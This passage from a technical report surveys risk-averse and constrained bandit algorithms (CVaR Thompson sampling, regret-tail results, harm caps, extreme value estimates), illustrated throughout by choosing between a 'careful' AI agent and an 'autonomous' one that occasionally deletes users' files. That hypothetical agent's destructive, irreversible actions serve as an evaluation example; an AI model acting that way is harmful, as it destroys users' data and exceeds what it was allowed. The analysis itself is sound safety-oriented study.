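Baudry and colleagues instead adapted Thompson sampling, in two versions. One of them, M-CVTS, is for rewards that can take only a known, finite list of values. Each round goes as follows.

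1. For each arm, the algorithm keeps a count of how often each value has occurred, starting every count at 1.
2. It draws a random set of probabilities for the arm's values, centred on those counts and more variable when the counts are small.
3. It calculates the CVaR that the arm would have under the drawn probabilities.
4. It plays the arm with the highest result and adds 1 to the count of the value it observes.

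B-CVTS is for continuous rewards with a known upper limit. For each arm, it keeps a list of every reward the arm has produced, plus one entry equal to the upper limit. It gives the entries random weights that add up to 1 and calculates the CVaR of the weighted list. At q = 1, both versions reduce to existing Thompson sampling algorithms for the average.

Their performance matches a lower bound that Baudry and colleagues also prove. Any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem must play a worse arm at least about ln T/D times, where D is the smallest KL divergence between that arm's true distribution and one whose CVaR is at least as high as the best arm's. If a slight change in an arm's distribution would make it the best, the algorithm needs many trials to rule out that it is. Earlier CVaR algorithms also had logarithmic regret, but their constants were larger or had not been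 shown to be the best possible.

One comparison used 1,000 randomly generated problems with five arms, rewards between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1, and 10,000 rounds. The table gives the average CVaR regret.

| Level q | U-UCB | CVaR-UCB | M-CVTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 633.1 | 219.7 | 38.8 |
| 50% | 368.8 | 187.9 | 48.9 |
| 90% | 188.5 | 186.2 | 42.7 |

With 30 arms and q = 5%, the regret of CVaR-UCB rose from about 2,000 after 10,000 rounds to 6,900 after 40,000. Over the same interval, the regret of B-CVTS rose from 211 to 264.

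They also tested B-CVTS on a farming decision, using a crop simulator to generate maize yields for four planting dates on poor soil. Planting on day 87 of the year gives the highest mean yield, 3,629 kg per hectare against 3,586 for day 102. In the worst 5% of seasons, however, day 102 averages 538 kg and day 87 only 287. A family that eats its own maize may reasonably want a different date from a farmer who sells it, and the CVaR level q can be set to suit either. At q = 5%, B-CVTS had about a quarter of CVaR-UCB's regret.

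These simulated rewards are all of a similar size, unlike the file-deletion rewards. Suppose the company lists −500, 0 and 1 as possible values for both agents and runs M-CVTS at q = 5%. Each count starts at 1, as if each agent had already caused one deletion, so every draw includes some chance of a deletion, and M-CVTS picks the agent with the smaller drawn chance. Until a real deletion happens, an agent's probability of being picked is roughly its share of the sessions so far. The agent that got more sessions early on therefore tends to keep getting more, and completion rates have almost no effect.

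B-CVTS adds only the best possible reward to each list, so the lists contain no imaginary deletions. Until the first real deletion, nearly every draw gives both agents a CVaR of 0, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. Neither result contradicts the proofs, which describe what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

### The highest mean among arms with an acceptable CVaR

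Maximising CVaR alone does not distinguish the careful agent from one that does nothing. Baudry and colleagues mention a variant that maximises the average reward but limits how often it plays arms whose CVaR is too low. With a CVaR threshold of −0.1 at q = 5%, the autonomous agent fails the condition. The careful and idle agents both pass, and the variant favours the careful agent because its mean reward is 0.60, compared with 0 for the idle one.

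As long as ordinary failures make up more than 5% of sessions, a threshold of −0.1 with a penalty of 500 allows at most 1 deletion per 100,000 sessions. That limit is easier to defend to a user than a value of q, though a company that wants one could also limit the deletion rate directly, without a penalty.

Zhu and Tan adapted Thompson sampling to this setting in 2020, but Baudry and colleagues report that the analysis covers only bell-shaped rewards. That assumption is dangerous here because it would make the autonomous agent look safer than the careful one. A bell curve fitted to clean sessions gives the autonomous agent a CVaR at 5% of about −0.32 and the careful agent about −0.41, because the autonomous agent's higher completion rate gives it a higher mean and a smaller spread.

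### One algorithm for many risk measures

Randomly weighting past rewards works for more than CVaR, because a computer can calculate almost any risk measure on a weighted list. Chang and Tan proposed the general algorithm in 2022 but could not prove that it reaches the lowest possible regret. Their proof technique produced an error factor that grew roughly as n to the power n/2, where n is the number of past rewards, and this factor dominated the other terms.

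Chang removes the obstacle by grouping the rewards into a fixed number of bins, M, only in the proof. The random weights within a bin add up to a single weight, so there are at most M to track, and the error factor shrinks to a fixed power of n. The result holds for any continuous risk measure, meaning one that changes only slightly when the distribution does. CVaR, mean-variance, entropic risk and the Sharpe ratio (the mean divided by the standard deviation) all qualify. A variant covers unbounded rewards if large deviations are as rare as in a bell curve.

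In four simulations, each with two arms, 10,000 rounds and 200 repetitions, the algorithm's regret stayed close to the theoretical minimum. All four used smooth distributions, and the theorem also requires that no single reward value has a positive probability. The file-deletion rewards take only the values −500, 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't cover them. M-CVTS is the better match because its proof covers rewards with a finite list of possible values. The simulated algorithm also has to store past rewards, and its work per round grows with their number, so an experiment twice as long takes about four times the computing.

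### Caution about beliefs

All of these algorithms apply risk aversion to an arm's outcomes, but a learner can instead be cautious about its own estimates. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate CVaR over the learner's beliefs about an arm's mean reward. In this report's notation, where q is the worst fraction, their bandit algorithm draws 1/q possible means for each arm from the learner's current beliefs, scores the arm by the lowest of them, and plays the arm with the highest score. It draws 20 means per arm at q = 5% and only one at q = 1, where it is ordinary Thompson sampling.

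Suppose the careful agent has completed 60% of 10,000 sessions and the autonomous agent 66% of 100, with no deletions so far. The lowest of 20 draws is on average about 1.9 standard deviations below the estimate, so the careful agent scores about 0.59 and the autonomous agent about 0.57. The learner therefore usually chooses the careful agent. Once the autonomous agent also has 10,000 sessions, its score is about 0.65 and it gets nearly all the traffic.

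Wang and Zhou prove, for the more general problem in which actions also affect later situations, that this pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of observations N grows. They count this as an advantage because the learner becomes less cautious as it learns more. In the file-deletion example, however, a learner with unlimited data maximises the mean, which favours the autonomous agent, so caution about beliefs does not fix a failure of objective. It helps with a failure of evidence only if the beliefs allow for a deletion, and the algorithm's model of bell-shaped noise around a mean does not.

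One regret bound for this algorithm grows as √T ln T, but it measures regret against the arm that scores best under the learner's current beliefs. A learner that always played that arm would have zero regret by this definition, however wrong its beliefs were. Wang and Zhou therefore also prove that ordinary regret is sublinear.

### Caution about the whole run

A company could also apply CVaR to the total reward of an experiment, and some researchers do measure risk over the full sequence of rewards. In the file-deletion example, switching from CVaR per session to CVaR per run, both at the 5% level, changes the choice from the careful agent to the autonomous one. Over a million sessions, the autonomous agent's total reward averages 635,000, and about 627,600 in the worst 5% of runs. The careful agent's total averages about 599,000 in its worst 5% of runs. The autonomous agent deletes files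 close to 50 times in nearly every run of that length, so even its worst totals are close to its average.

Concern about the whole run makes more sense for a different problem, the chance that the algorithm settles on the wrong arm. A company usually runs an experiment once, and a low expected regret is little comfort if that one run goes badly. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms whose expected regret grows as slowly as theory allows, including Thompson sampling and a refined UCB called KL-UCB. For many continuous reward distributions they show that

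P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for large x, up to a fixed fraction of the number of rounds. The sign ≈ means agreement on a logarithmic scale. A regret ten times as large is only about ten times less likely, whereas under a bell curve it would be practically impossible.

Very large regret is caused by bad luck at the start. If the best arm performs poorly in its first trials, the algorithm ranks it below the others and gives it only as many trials as a worse arm gets, a number proportional to ln T. Bad luck over so few trials has a probability of about 1/T, which is not exponentially small. Overrating a worse arm would cause such regret only if that arm had good luck over nearly all T rounds, because the algorithm keeps playing it and learning about it. Fan and Glynn confirm this by proving that in runs with very large regret, the worse arms' averages are close to their true values.

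Their proof also shows why efficiency creates the risk. They imagine a second world in which the real world's best arm is the worst one. An efficient algorithm would give up on that arm after a number of trials proportional to ln T. The same few bad results can occur by chance in the real world, and the algorithm would then give up on the best arm, because the data are identical. Such runs barely affect the expected regret, since a regret proportional to T with probability 1/T adds only a constant, but they make the average squared regret grow at least roughly in proportion to T.

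If KL-UCB assumes a smaller variance than the best arm's rewards have, even its expected regret can grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds. The autonomous agent's rewards have a variance of 12.8 because of the deletions, while the variance of yes-or-no rewards is at most 0.25.

Fan and Glynn propose exploring more to make large regrets less likely. If a UCB algorithm explores 1 + b times as much, the probability of a regret above x falls to about 1/x^(1+b), while the expected regret rises by roughly a factor of 1 + b. For example, doubling the exploration lowers the probability from about 1/x to about 1/x² and roughly doubles the expected regret.

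The tail is also lighter when rewards can take their lowest value with positive probability, as yes-or-no rewards do. For KL-UCB, Fan and Glynn's formula gives a tail of 1/x^1.18 when two arms succeed 66% and 60% of the time, and 1/x^3.3 when they succeed 90% and 50% of the time. The tail is therefore heaviest when the two best arms are close.

These exact results covered only families of distributions described by a single number. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend them to much broader classes, using a version of UCB that considers every distribution compatible with the data. For rewards in a bounded range, and for some heavy-tailed ones, they prove that the probability of playing the second-best arm more than x times is at most about 1/x, though this bound may be too high. If rewards take finitely many known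 values, their upper bound exactly matches the lower bound. They leave the tail of Thompson sampling open. None of these theorems covers CVaR regret, but CVaR Thompson sampling may well have the same weakness, since it also plays worse arms only a logarithmic number of times.

The finite case does cover the file-deletion rewards if the bandit maximises the mean. With −500, 0 and 1 as possible values, the formula gives a tail of about 1/x^1.06, heavier than the 1/x^1.18 for completions alone, because a few early deletions are enough to make the autonomous agent look terrible. This happens, for example, if the agent deletes a user's files in its 100th session and the algorithm then abandons it. Such a run does very badly on average reward, with regret of up to 35,000 over a million sessions, but hardly any more users lose their files after that first deletion. Extra exploration would make such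 runs rarer, so more people would lose their files on average.

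## What if harm is measured separately and given a limit?

CVaR still puts deletions and completed tasks on one scale, so the company has to choose both a penalty and a level q. A constrained bandit instead measures a reward and a harm separately in each trial, and maximises the reward while keeping the harm under a cap. The company then has to decide how many deletions it will accept, rather than how many completed tasks a user's files are worth.

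In the file-deletion example, the reward is 1 for a completed task and the harm is 1 for a deletion. Suppose the company sets a cap of 1 deletion per 100,000 sessions. The autonomous agent deletes files five times as often as the cap allows. The careful agent never deletes files, so it is the safe fallback. Its slack, the margin by which it meets the cap, is the full 1 in 100,000.

A deletion is easy to count, but other harms are harder to define. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) counts a person as harmed if they do worse than they would have under a baseline option. In its example, four patients each choose between surgery and medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication in half the cases. Using surgery only at the first stage gives 29 and halves the harm. Nobody can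 observe the same patient under both treatments, so the method relies on an assumption about how closely the two outcomes are related that the data cannot confirm.

### Four kinds of limit

A cap of 1 in 100,000 can mean four things. The table's last column shows what each allows over a million sessions if the company knows both agents' deletion rates.

| What the limit applies to | What the algorithm must satisfy | What it permits in the example |
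|---|---|---|
| Total harm over the experiment | All harms together stay within a fixed amount, here 10 deletions | The autonomous agent for about 200,000 sessions, in any order |
| Expected harm in each round | The cap holds on average over the algorithm's random choice of arm | A 20% chance of the autonomous agent for every user, and about 10 deletions |
| Every arm played, with high probability | Each chosen arm's own mean harm is under the cap, unless the estimates are badly wrong | No sessions with the autonomous agent, but any number with an agent that deletes files once in 200,000 sessions |
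| Harm that actually occurs in each round | The harm stays under a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ | At δ = 1%, the autonomous agent for everyone, and about 50 deletions |

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced the best-known model with a limit on the total. Every trial uses up some of one or more limited resources, and the experiment stops when any of them runs out. A typical case is a shop that tests prices while it has a fixed number of items to sell. The best policy may have to mix arms. If each of several arms uses up a different resource, playing them in turn can earn several times as much as playing any one throughout. In the agent example, the best mix gives the autonomous agent a fifth of the sessions and completes 12,000 more tasks than the careful agent alone.

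Learning that mix is hard when the limit is small. Badanidiyuru and colleagues' regret bound is roughly the best possible total reward times √(m/B), where m is the number of arms and B is the smallest resource limit. With two agents and a limit of 10 deletions, √(2/10) is 0.45, so the algorithm might lose 45% of completed tasks while trying to gain 2%. They prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

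Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, require the expected total harm to stay within the cap after every round. As in a conservative bandit, an algorithm can still use earlier safe rounds to offset later harmful ones. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, call this "banking" safety and "spending" it. They prevent this by counting only the amount by which each round exceeds the cap, so a safe round cannot cancel a harmful one.

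A limit on each round's expected harm does not protect individuals either. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, a 2020 paper on this kind of limit, averages the harm over the algorithm's random choice of arm and needs a safe action whose harm is known to be below the limit. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, object to this approach with a two-armed example. One arm earns 1/2 and never does harm, and the other earns 1 and always does harm. With a limit of 10%, the best policy gives each user the harmful arm with probability 1/10. The three researchers point out that alternating between ineffective placebos and effective but harmful doses does no good in a clinical trial.

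*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, published in 2019, instead requires every chosen action to be safe with high probability. To meet this requirement from the first round, an algorithm must start from an option known to be safe and move outwards carefully. Gangrade and Saligrama call this requirement hard enforcement. Soft enforcement allows some violations, as long as their total grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

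### A penalty that adjusts itself

Many constrained algorithms turn the limit on harm back into a penalty, but they use the data to set the penalty's size. A fixed penalty is hard to choose. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, smooth penalties generally match the constraint exactly only as their weight grows without bound, and large weights make learning noisier and can make it overcautious.

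In the file-deletion example, no fixed weight produces the best mix. The autonomous agent gets every session if the weight is below the break-even penalty of 1,200 completed tasks per deletion, and none if the weight is above it. An adjustable weight can move back and forth across that value until the autonomous agent's share averages 20%.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the weight as follows.

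1. It keeps a tally of how far the harm so far has exceeded the cap. The tally starts at 0 and never goes below it.
2. It gives each option a score, which is an optimistic estimate of its reward minus its harm times a weight. The weight is the tally divided by a number that grows with the square root of the round.
3. It plays the option with the highest score.
4. It adds the round's harm to the tally and subtracts the cap. It also adds a small safety margin, which shrinks over time.

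The main version assumes that the algorithm sees the harm of every option before choosing, as a hospital can when it checks how many beds each ward has left. A variant covers harms that the algorithm sees only after choosing, provided they depend linearly on known features.

Slack determines how quickly the algorithm can recover. While the tally is high, the algorithm chooses options with little harm, and each such round lowers the tally by at most the slack. Ignoring the safety margin, a deletion adds almost 1 to the tally and a careful session removes 1/100,000, so offsetting one deletion takes about 100,000 careful sessions. If the slack were 10%, it would take about ten.

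The guarantees also depend on the slack. Liu and colleagues prove that the constraint holds in every round after a certain point, and that this point doesn't depend on the length of the experiment. But with a single constraint, the safety margin in step 4 is √(6/t) in round t, and no option can satisfy the tightened cap until this margin falls below the slack. With a slack of 1 in 100,000, that takes 60 billion sessions. The paper's own tests were much easier. In one, which assigned patients to hospital wards, violations disappeared after 32 to 54 rounds.

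Hard enforcement has a similar drawback. Gangrade and Saligrama's regret bound includes a factor of 1 + gap/slack, where the gap is how much less the safe fallback earns than the best permitted choice. The best mix of the two agents earns 0.612 per session and the careful agent earns 0.60, so with a slack of 0.00001 the factor is 1 + 0.012/0.00001 = 1,201. Over a million sessions, the bound would exceed a million tasks, which is more than the company could lose.

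*Online Learning under Budget and ROI Constraints via Weak Adaptivity* (2023) shows that even if a company doesn't know its slack, the weight stays below 2/slack with high probability, as long as the learner adapts quickly enough in every period. If the weight rose further, the learner would do better to switch to the safe option, and the tally would stop growing. In the example, this limit is 200,000, far above the 1,200 at which the two agents tie.

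A penalty method has one part that picks arms and another that sets the penalty's weight, and ordinary low regret in both does not guarantee few violations. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (2024) constructs a three-phase experiment in which both parts have zero regret or less, yet violations grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This happens because the learner does so well in the first two phases that its good results offset a very poor third phase.

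Some algorithms need no slack. One of Gangrade and Saligrama's methods, R-COLTS, requires only that some permitted action exists. It draws several random versions of the reward and harm estimates and acts on the most favourable one. Its regret and total excess harm are both of order √T over T rounds. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) reaches similar rates for an easier problem, in which the learner sees the full reward and harm functions after each round.

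These guarantees are weak for rare events. Over a million sessions, √T is 1,000, while using the autonomous agent in every session would exceed the cap by only 40 deletions.

### Limiting the harm that actually occurs

All the guarantees so far concern mean harm. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) instead limits the harm that each round actually produces. Its setting is dosing, where a higher dose raises the average benefit and harm but also makes both less predictable, so the same patient may tolerate a dose one day and react badly to it the next.

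Their constraint is that, in every round, the harm stays below a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume that the harm is a known increasing function g of the dose, multiplied by the patient's average sensitivity plus noise. A dose meets the constraint if

g(dose) × (average sensitivity + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ threshold

where κ is a known bound on how widely the noise spreads. A limit on the mean alone would leave out the κ term. The algorithm uses the highest sensitivity that fits the data and an optimistic estimate of the benefit. If it expects a benefit, it gives the largest dose that passes. A dose of zero does no harm, so the algorithm does not need to be told about a safe option in advance.

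In the experiments, harm exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limited only expected harm. The gap was widest at the strictest threshold.

A failure rate of 0.02% is 1 in 5,000, four times the rate at which the autonomous agent deletes files. The method also relies on reducing the dose, and a company can't give a user 5% of a session. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, κ can be set at 1/2, and with δ = 1/100,000 the noise term is about 2.4. A deletion counts as a harm of only 1, so the formula would never allow a full session, even with the careful agent. Without the formula, the constraint only requires the chance of a deletion to be at most δ, and the algorithm again has to estimate a very small rate.

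### Optimistic about reward and harm

Chen and colleagues limit the mean harm of each arm but allow the algorithm to exceed the limit at times while it learns. Their doubly optimistic strategy uses optimistic estimates of both the reward and the harm of an uncertain arm.

1. It plays each arm once.
2. In every later round, it calculates a lower confidence bound on each arm's mean harm.
3. It keeps every arm whose lower bound is at or below the cap. These arms might be safe.
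4. Among them, it plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound on reward.
5. It records the reward and the harm, and both bounds tighten.

The lower bound on an arm's harm rarely rises above its true harm, so a safe arm stays available with high probability. Each trial brings the bound closer to the true harm, so the algorithm eventually stops choosing an arm whose harm exceeds the cap.

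Chen and colleagues change the definition of regret to match. Each play adds either the arm's reward shortfall compared with the best safe arm or its excess harm over the cap, whichever is larger. An unsafe arm therefore gets no credit for a high reward. They prove that the expected number of plays of an unsafe arm grows at most as

ln T / d

plus smaller terms, where d is the larger of two KL divergences. One compares the arm's harm with the cap, and the other its reward with the best safe arm's. An arm that is both unsafe and unrewarding drops out for whichever reason the data reveal first. Where the arm earns more than the best safe one, as the autonomous agent does, only the harm counts. They also show that no algorithm that performs reasonably on every problem can keep the count below the order of ln T.

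Simulations compared the doubly optimistic strategy with two methods designed for average limits. In the case more favourable to those methods, four arms did harm 0%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, the cap was 50%, and the arm at 50% was the best choice. Over 50,000 rounds, the doubly optimistic strategy played the unsafe arm about 550 times, while the other two methods each played it at least 8,000 times. In the second case, an equal mix of the 40% and 60% arms was as good on average as the 50% arm. The methods for average limits did not distinguish the mix from the safe arm, so their unsafe plays kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

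The algorithm was also tested on published data for five doses of an arthritis drug, with a cap of 21% on infections. The largest dose helped 53.7% of patients, but 29.3% got infections. The 75 mg dose helped 46.9%, and 18.4% got infections. Versions that used Thompson sampling for the reward did better than versions that used confidence bounds. Thompson sampling does not work for the harm, because if the best arm's harm is exactly at the cap, a random draw will be above the cap about half the time, and the algorithm will keep rejecting that arm.

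### The file-deletion example

At first, an optimistic learner gives the autonomous agent nearly every session, because the agent has a higher completion rate and there is no evidence yet that it deletes too many files. The lower confidence bound on its deletion rate is zero until the first deletion.

Suppose the company uses a one-sided 95% bound for rare events, based on the Poisson distribution. After three deletions in n sessions, the lower bound is 0.82/n, which is above 1 in 100,000 if n is less than about 82,000. The third deletion occurs on average in session 60,000, so the learner typically drops the agent at about that point. The second occurs on average in session 40,000, slightly too late for the lower bound to exceed 1 in 100,000. The result varies considerably by chance, as the table shows.

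| Deletion | Average session | Agent is dropped if it occurs before session | Chance that the agent is dropped at this deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20,000 | 5,100 | 23% |
| Second | 40,000 | 35,500 | 35% |
| Third | 60,000 | 81,800 | 24% |
| Fourth or later | 80,000 or later | 136,600 or later | 18% |

The agent deletes the files of 2.5 users on average before it is dropped, compared with about 50 if it had handled all million sessions. That is a large improvement on every method that maximises the mean.

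The calculation does not correct for checking the bound repeatedly, and each check is another chance to be wrong. An agent that deleted files exactly once in 100,000 sessions would meet the cap, but it would have an 11% chance, rather than the nominal 5%, of being dropped by its third deletion. Chen and colleagues' bounds allow for repeated checks, which makes them much slower to rule out an agent. With their formula, the autonomous agent would keep almost all the traffic for about 516,000 sessions and delete the files of about 26 people. A limit on the total would have allowed only 10 deletions in the whole experiment.

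### When a few unsafe plays are tolerable

Chen and colleagues defend unsafe plays on the grounds that small violations are acceptable in exchange for information. If a dose causes somewhat more nausea than the limit allows, a few patients can bear it so that researchers can find a drug that works for everyone. In Chen and colleagues' regret measure, a play that slightly exceeds the limit adds only slightly to the regret. They also note that it would be unreasonable to count all unsafe plays equally, whatever the size of the violation, because an arm just over the limit can take an enormous number of trials to detect.

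This argument works well for nausea, which is mild and passes. It holds only if each harm is bounded and the patient recovers from it, in which case the mean excess is a fair summary of the harm from an unsafe play.

The mean excess understates how serious deletions are. Each autonomous session exceeds the cap by 0.00004, so the 516,000 sessions add about 21 to the regret. An agent that completed 54% of tasks instead of 60% would add the same amount in 350 sessions. Although the company has measured deletions separately, the regret again gives losing one user's files the same weight as failing to complete one task.

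The strategy also does not become more careful when the harm is worse. Under Chen and colleagues' bounds, the number of harms before an arm is dropped depends mainly on how many times its rate exceeds the cap. An arm at five times the cap is dropped after about 26 harms, and one at a hundred times the cap after about four. The formula does not include severity, so the same 26 would apply if each harm were a death. With a lower cap, the company would count a smaller rate as unsafe, but the learner would still need at least one harm to rule an arm out, because the lower bound on the arm's rate stays at zero until then.

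## What can an algorithm learn before the first catastrophe happens?

The constrained bandit can't drop the autonomous agent until a deletion appears in its data, and neither can any other method that relies on the data alone. After 10,000 sessions each without a deletion, the autonomous agent has the higher average reward, about 0.66 versus 0.60. The two agents tie at 0 on estimated CVaR at 5%, the average over the worst 5% of sessions. Both have an observed harm rate of zero, so both meet any cap on harm.

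Changing the objective would not put the careful agent ahead. With no deletions in the data, both agents' rewards are all 0 or 1, and the autonomous agent has more 1s. Any score that never falls when outcomes improve must therefore rate it at least as highly as the careful agent. Such scores include the mean, CVaR at every level, entropic risk and EVaR. Mean-variance can fall when outcomes improve, but it also favours the autonomous agent here, by 0.44 to 0.36 at γ = 1. CVaR at 5% allows for deletions up to twenty times as frequent as in the data, which is still zero because the data contain none.

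### What a clean record rules out

A record of sessions without a deletion limits how high the deletion rate is likely to be. If an agent has probability p of deleting files in each session, independently of the others, the chance of n clean sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. To be 95% confident that p is at most 1 in 100,000, the company needs enough clean sessions that this chance would be at most 5% if p were 1 in 100,000. That takes 100,000 × ln 20, or about 300,000 clean sessions.

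An agent as bad as the autonomous one usually causes a deletion much sooner. *Best arm identification in rare events* (Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja, 2023) shows that as an outcome becomes rarer, its count approaches a Poisson distribution and the wait for the first occurrence approaches an exponential one. The autonomous agent's first deletion comes after 20,000 sessions on average, but it comes within about 13,900 sessions half the time and takes more than 60,000 in 5% of cases.

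| Clean sessions | Highest deletion rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Lowest CVaR at 5% still plausible | Chance that the autonomous agent gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | −3.0 | 61% |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | −1.5 | 37% |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | −0.5 | 5% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | −0.1 | about 1 in 3 million |

A pessimistic learner would score each agent by the third column, which depends only on the length of the agent's clean record. It would rank the careful agent higher if that agent had 300,000 clean sessions and the autonomous one had 10,000, but would reverse the ranking if the autonomous agent had the longer clean record.

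The test also fails many acceptable agents. One that deletes files once in 200,000 sessions, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 300,000 sessions without a deletion. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would have to delete files no more than once in about 5.8 million sessions. The calculation assumes that the agent and its users stay the same, so strictly speaking the company would have to restart the count after each update.

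### Why 3 billion sessions by one method and 300,000 by another?

The autonomous agent's true CVaR at 5% is −0.5 and the careful agent's is 0, so an estimate accurate to within 0.25 would be roughly enough to tell them apart. How much data this takes depends on what the company is willing to assume.

The most general approach assumes only that rewards lie between −500 and 1. After n sessions, with 95% confidence, the observed share of sessions at or below any reward level is within √(ln 40/(2n)) of the true share, for all levels at once. CVaR-UCB uses the same allowance. In the worst case, the true probability of a −500 reward exceeds the observed share by the full allowance, which shifts the CVaR by 501/0.05, or about 10,000, times the allowance. Keeping the error within 0.25 requires an allowance of 0.000025, which takes about 3 billion sessions.

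The second approach relies on the worst 5% of sessions all being failures that differ only in whether files were lost. The CVaR is then −10,000 times the deletion rate, so the company only has to estimate a rate of 1 in 20,000 to within half its value. For a deletion rate p observed over n sessions, the margin of error is about 1.96√(p/n). It falls to 0.000025 after about 307,000 sessions, which contain about 15 deletions on average.

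Most of the gap comes from the variance, because the number of sessions needed is proportional to it. The general allowance has to be wide enough for an event that happens half the time, which has a variance of 1/4. A deletion has a variance of about 1/20,000, which is 5,000 times smaller. The remaining factor of about two comes from requiring a guarantee that covers all reward levels at once and doesn't use a bell-curve approximation.

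Other bounds fall in between. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) proves one whose margin of error shrinks when the estimated CVaR of the losses is small. If a completed task counts as a loss of 0, an ordinary failure as 1 and a deletion as 501, this bound requires about 13 million sessions. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) had already improved on the standard bounds from 2007, although Mhammedi and colleagues note that the 2019 bounds depend on the CVaR level more heavily than necessary.

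Even the least demanding of these estimates requires about 15 users to lose their files. With less data, the estimate moves in large steps. After 10,000 sessions, each deletion lowers the estimated CVaR by 500/(10,000 × 0.05) = 1, so the estimate can be 0, −1 or −2 but never the true −0.5.

### Heavy tails and wrong records

The general calculation assumed that the company knows the worst possible loss. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*. They require only that the average of loss^(1+λ) is finite for some λ between 0 and 1. A smaller λ allows more extreme losses. The error in the estimated CVaR shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ/(1+λ)), and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Halving the error takes four times as much data at λ = 1, eight times at λ = 0.5 and 32 times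 at λ = 0.25.

Changing a single observation can reverse a choice based on CVaR, even when one option is strictly better. Mulumudi and colleagues construct two such options for which the probability of drawing data this fragile falls only about as fast as n^(−λ), where n is the number of observations. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times more data makes that probability only about ten times smaller.

They also propose an estimator for data in which some records may be wrong. It splits the data into blocks, limits extreme losses within each block and takes the median of the blocks' results. This protects the estimate from corrupted records, but it can also hide real deletions. Suppose the company splits 300,000 autonomous sessions into 30 blocks of 10,000. About 61% of the blocks contain no deletion, so the estimated CVaR is usually 0 even though about 15 people have lost their files. This is consistent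 with the theorem, whose error term at this sample size is about 0.46 even if its unspecified constant is only 1.

Taking every record at face value can instead make a safe agent look risky. If a logging fault reported a false deletion in 1 of every 10,000 careful sessions, the careful agent's estimated CVaR would be −1, twice as bad as the autonomous agent's true value. For events this rare, checking each reported deletion by hand may work better for a company than using a more sophisticated average.

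### Extrapolating from moderate losses

An algorithm can use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, to estimate losses larger than any in the data. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) describes the standard method.

1. Choose a threshold u that a fair number of losses exceed.
2. Record by how much each of those losses exceeds it.
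3. Fit a curve from a particular family, the generalized Pareto distribution, to these excesses. It has a scale σ, which sets their typical size, and a shape ξ, which sets how slowly larger ones become rarer.
4. Use the curve to calculate the CVaR beyond the largest observed loss.

The formula, with s as the share of losses above u divided by q, is

CVaR at level q ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ)

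Theorems from the 1970s justify the curve. For nearly all common distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approach this family.

Suppose a company measures how many minutes of work each user loses because of an agent. The loss exceeds 10 minutes in 5% of sessions, and the fitted scale is also 10 minutes. The company wants the average loss in the worst 1 in 1,000 sessions. That average is about 131 minutes if ξ is 0.3, 273 if ξ is 0.5, and 732 if ξ is 0.7, so a modest error in ξ changes the estimate greatly. If ξ is 1 or more, the average is infinite.

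Choosing the threshold is difficult for the same reason. A high threshold leaves few losses to fit, and a low one includes ordinary losses that don't follow the curve. Troop and colleagues derive a correction for the error these ordinary losses cause, which allows a lower threshold and more data. In their experiments, the corrected estimator performed significantly better than competing ones. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) builds such estimates into a learning algorithm and uses a series of goodness-of-fit tests to pick the threshold. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) proposes using them to choose between actions.

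This approach does not work for the file-deletion rewards. Before the first deletion, every reward is 0 or 1, so there are no moderate losses to extrapolate from. Recording minutes of lost work instead would provide some, but the estimate would be useful only if the curve fitted to small losses also described deletions. An agent that often wastes ten minutes on a badly formatted table may have no tendency to erase a folder, and the reverse is also possible.

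Other CVaR methods rely on similar smoothness. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) assumes that the probability density of losses stays above some positive number over the whole range. A loss that jumps from 1 to 501 with nothing in between breaks that assumption.

### Bandit methods built for rare events

Best-arm identification is a different bandit problem, in which the algorithm stops once it can name the best arm with a chosen level of confidence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues study it for online advertising, where nearly every trial earns nothing and a rare sale earns a lot. After each batch of trials, their algorithm calculates which split would best distinguish the leading arm from its rivals and divides the next batch that way. It stops when the evidence for the leader passes a threshold.

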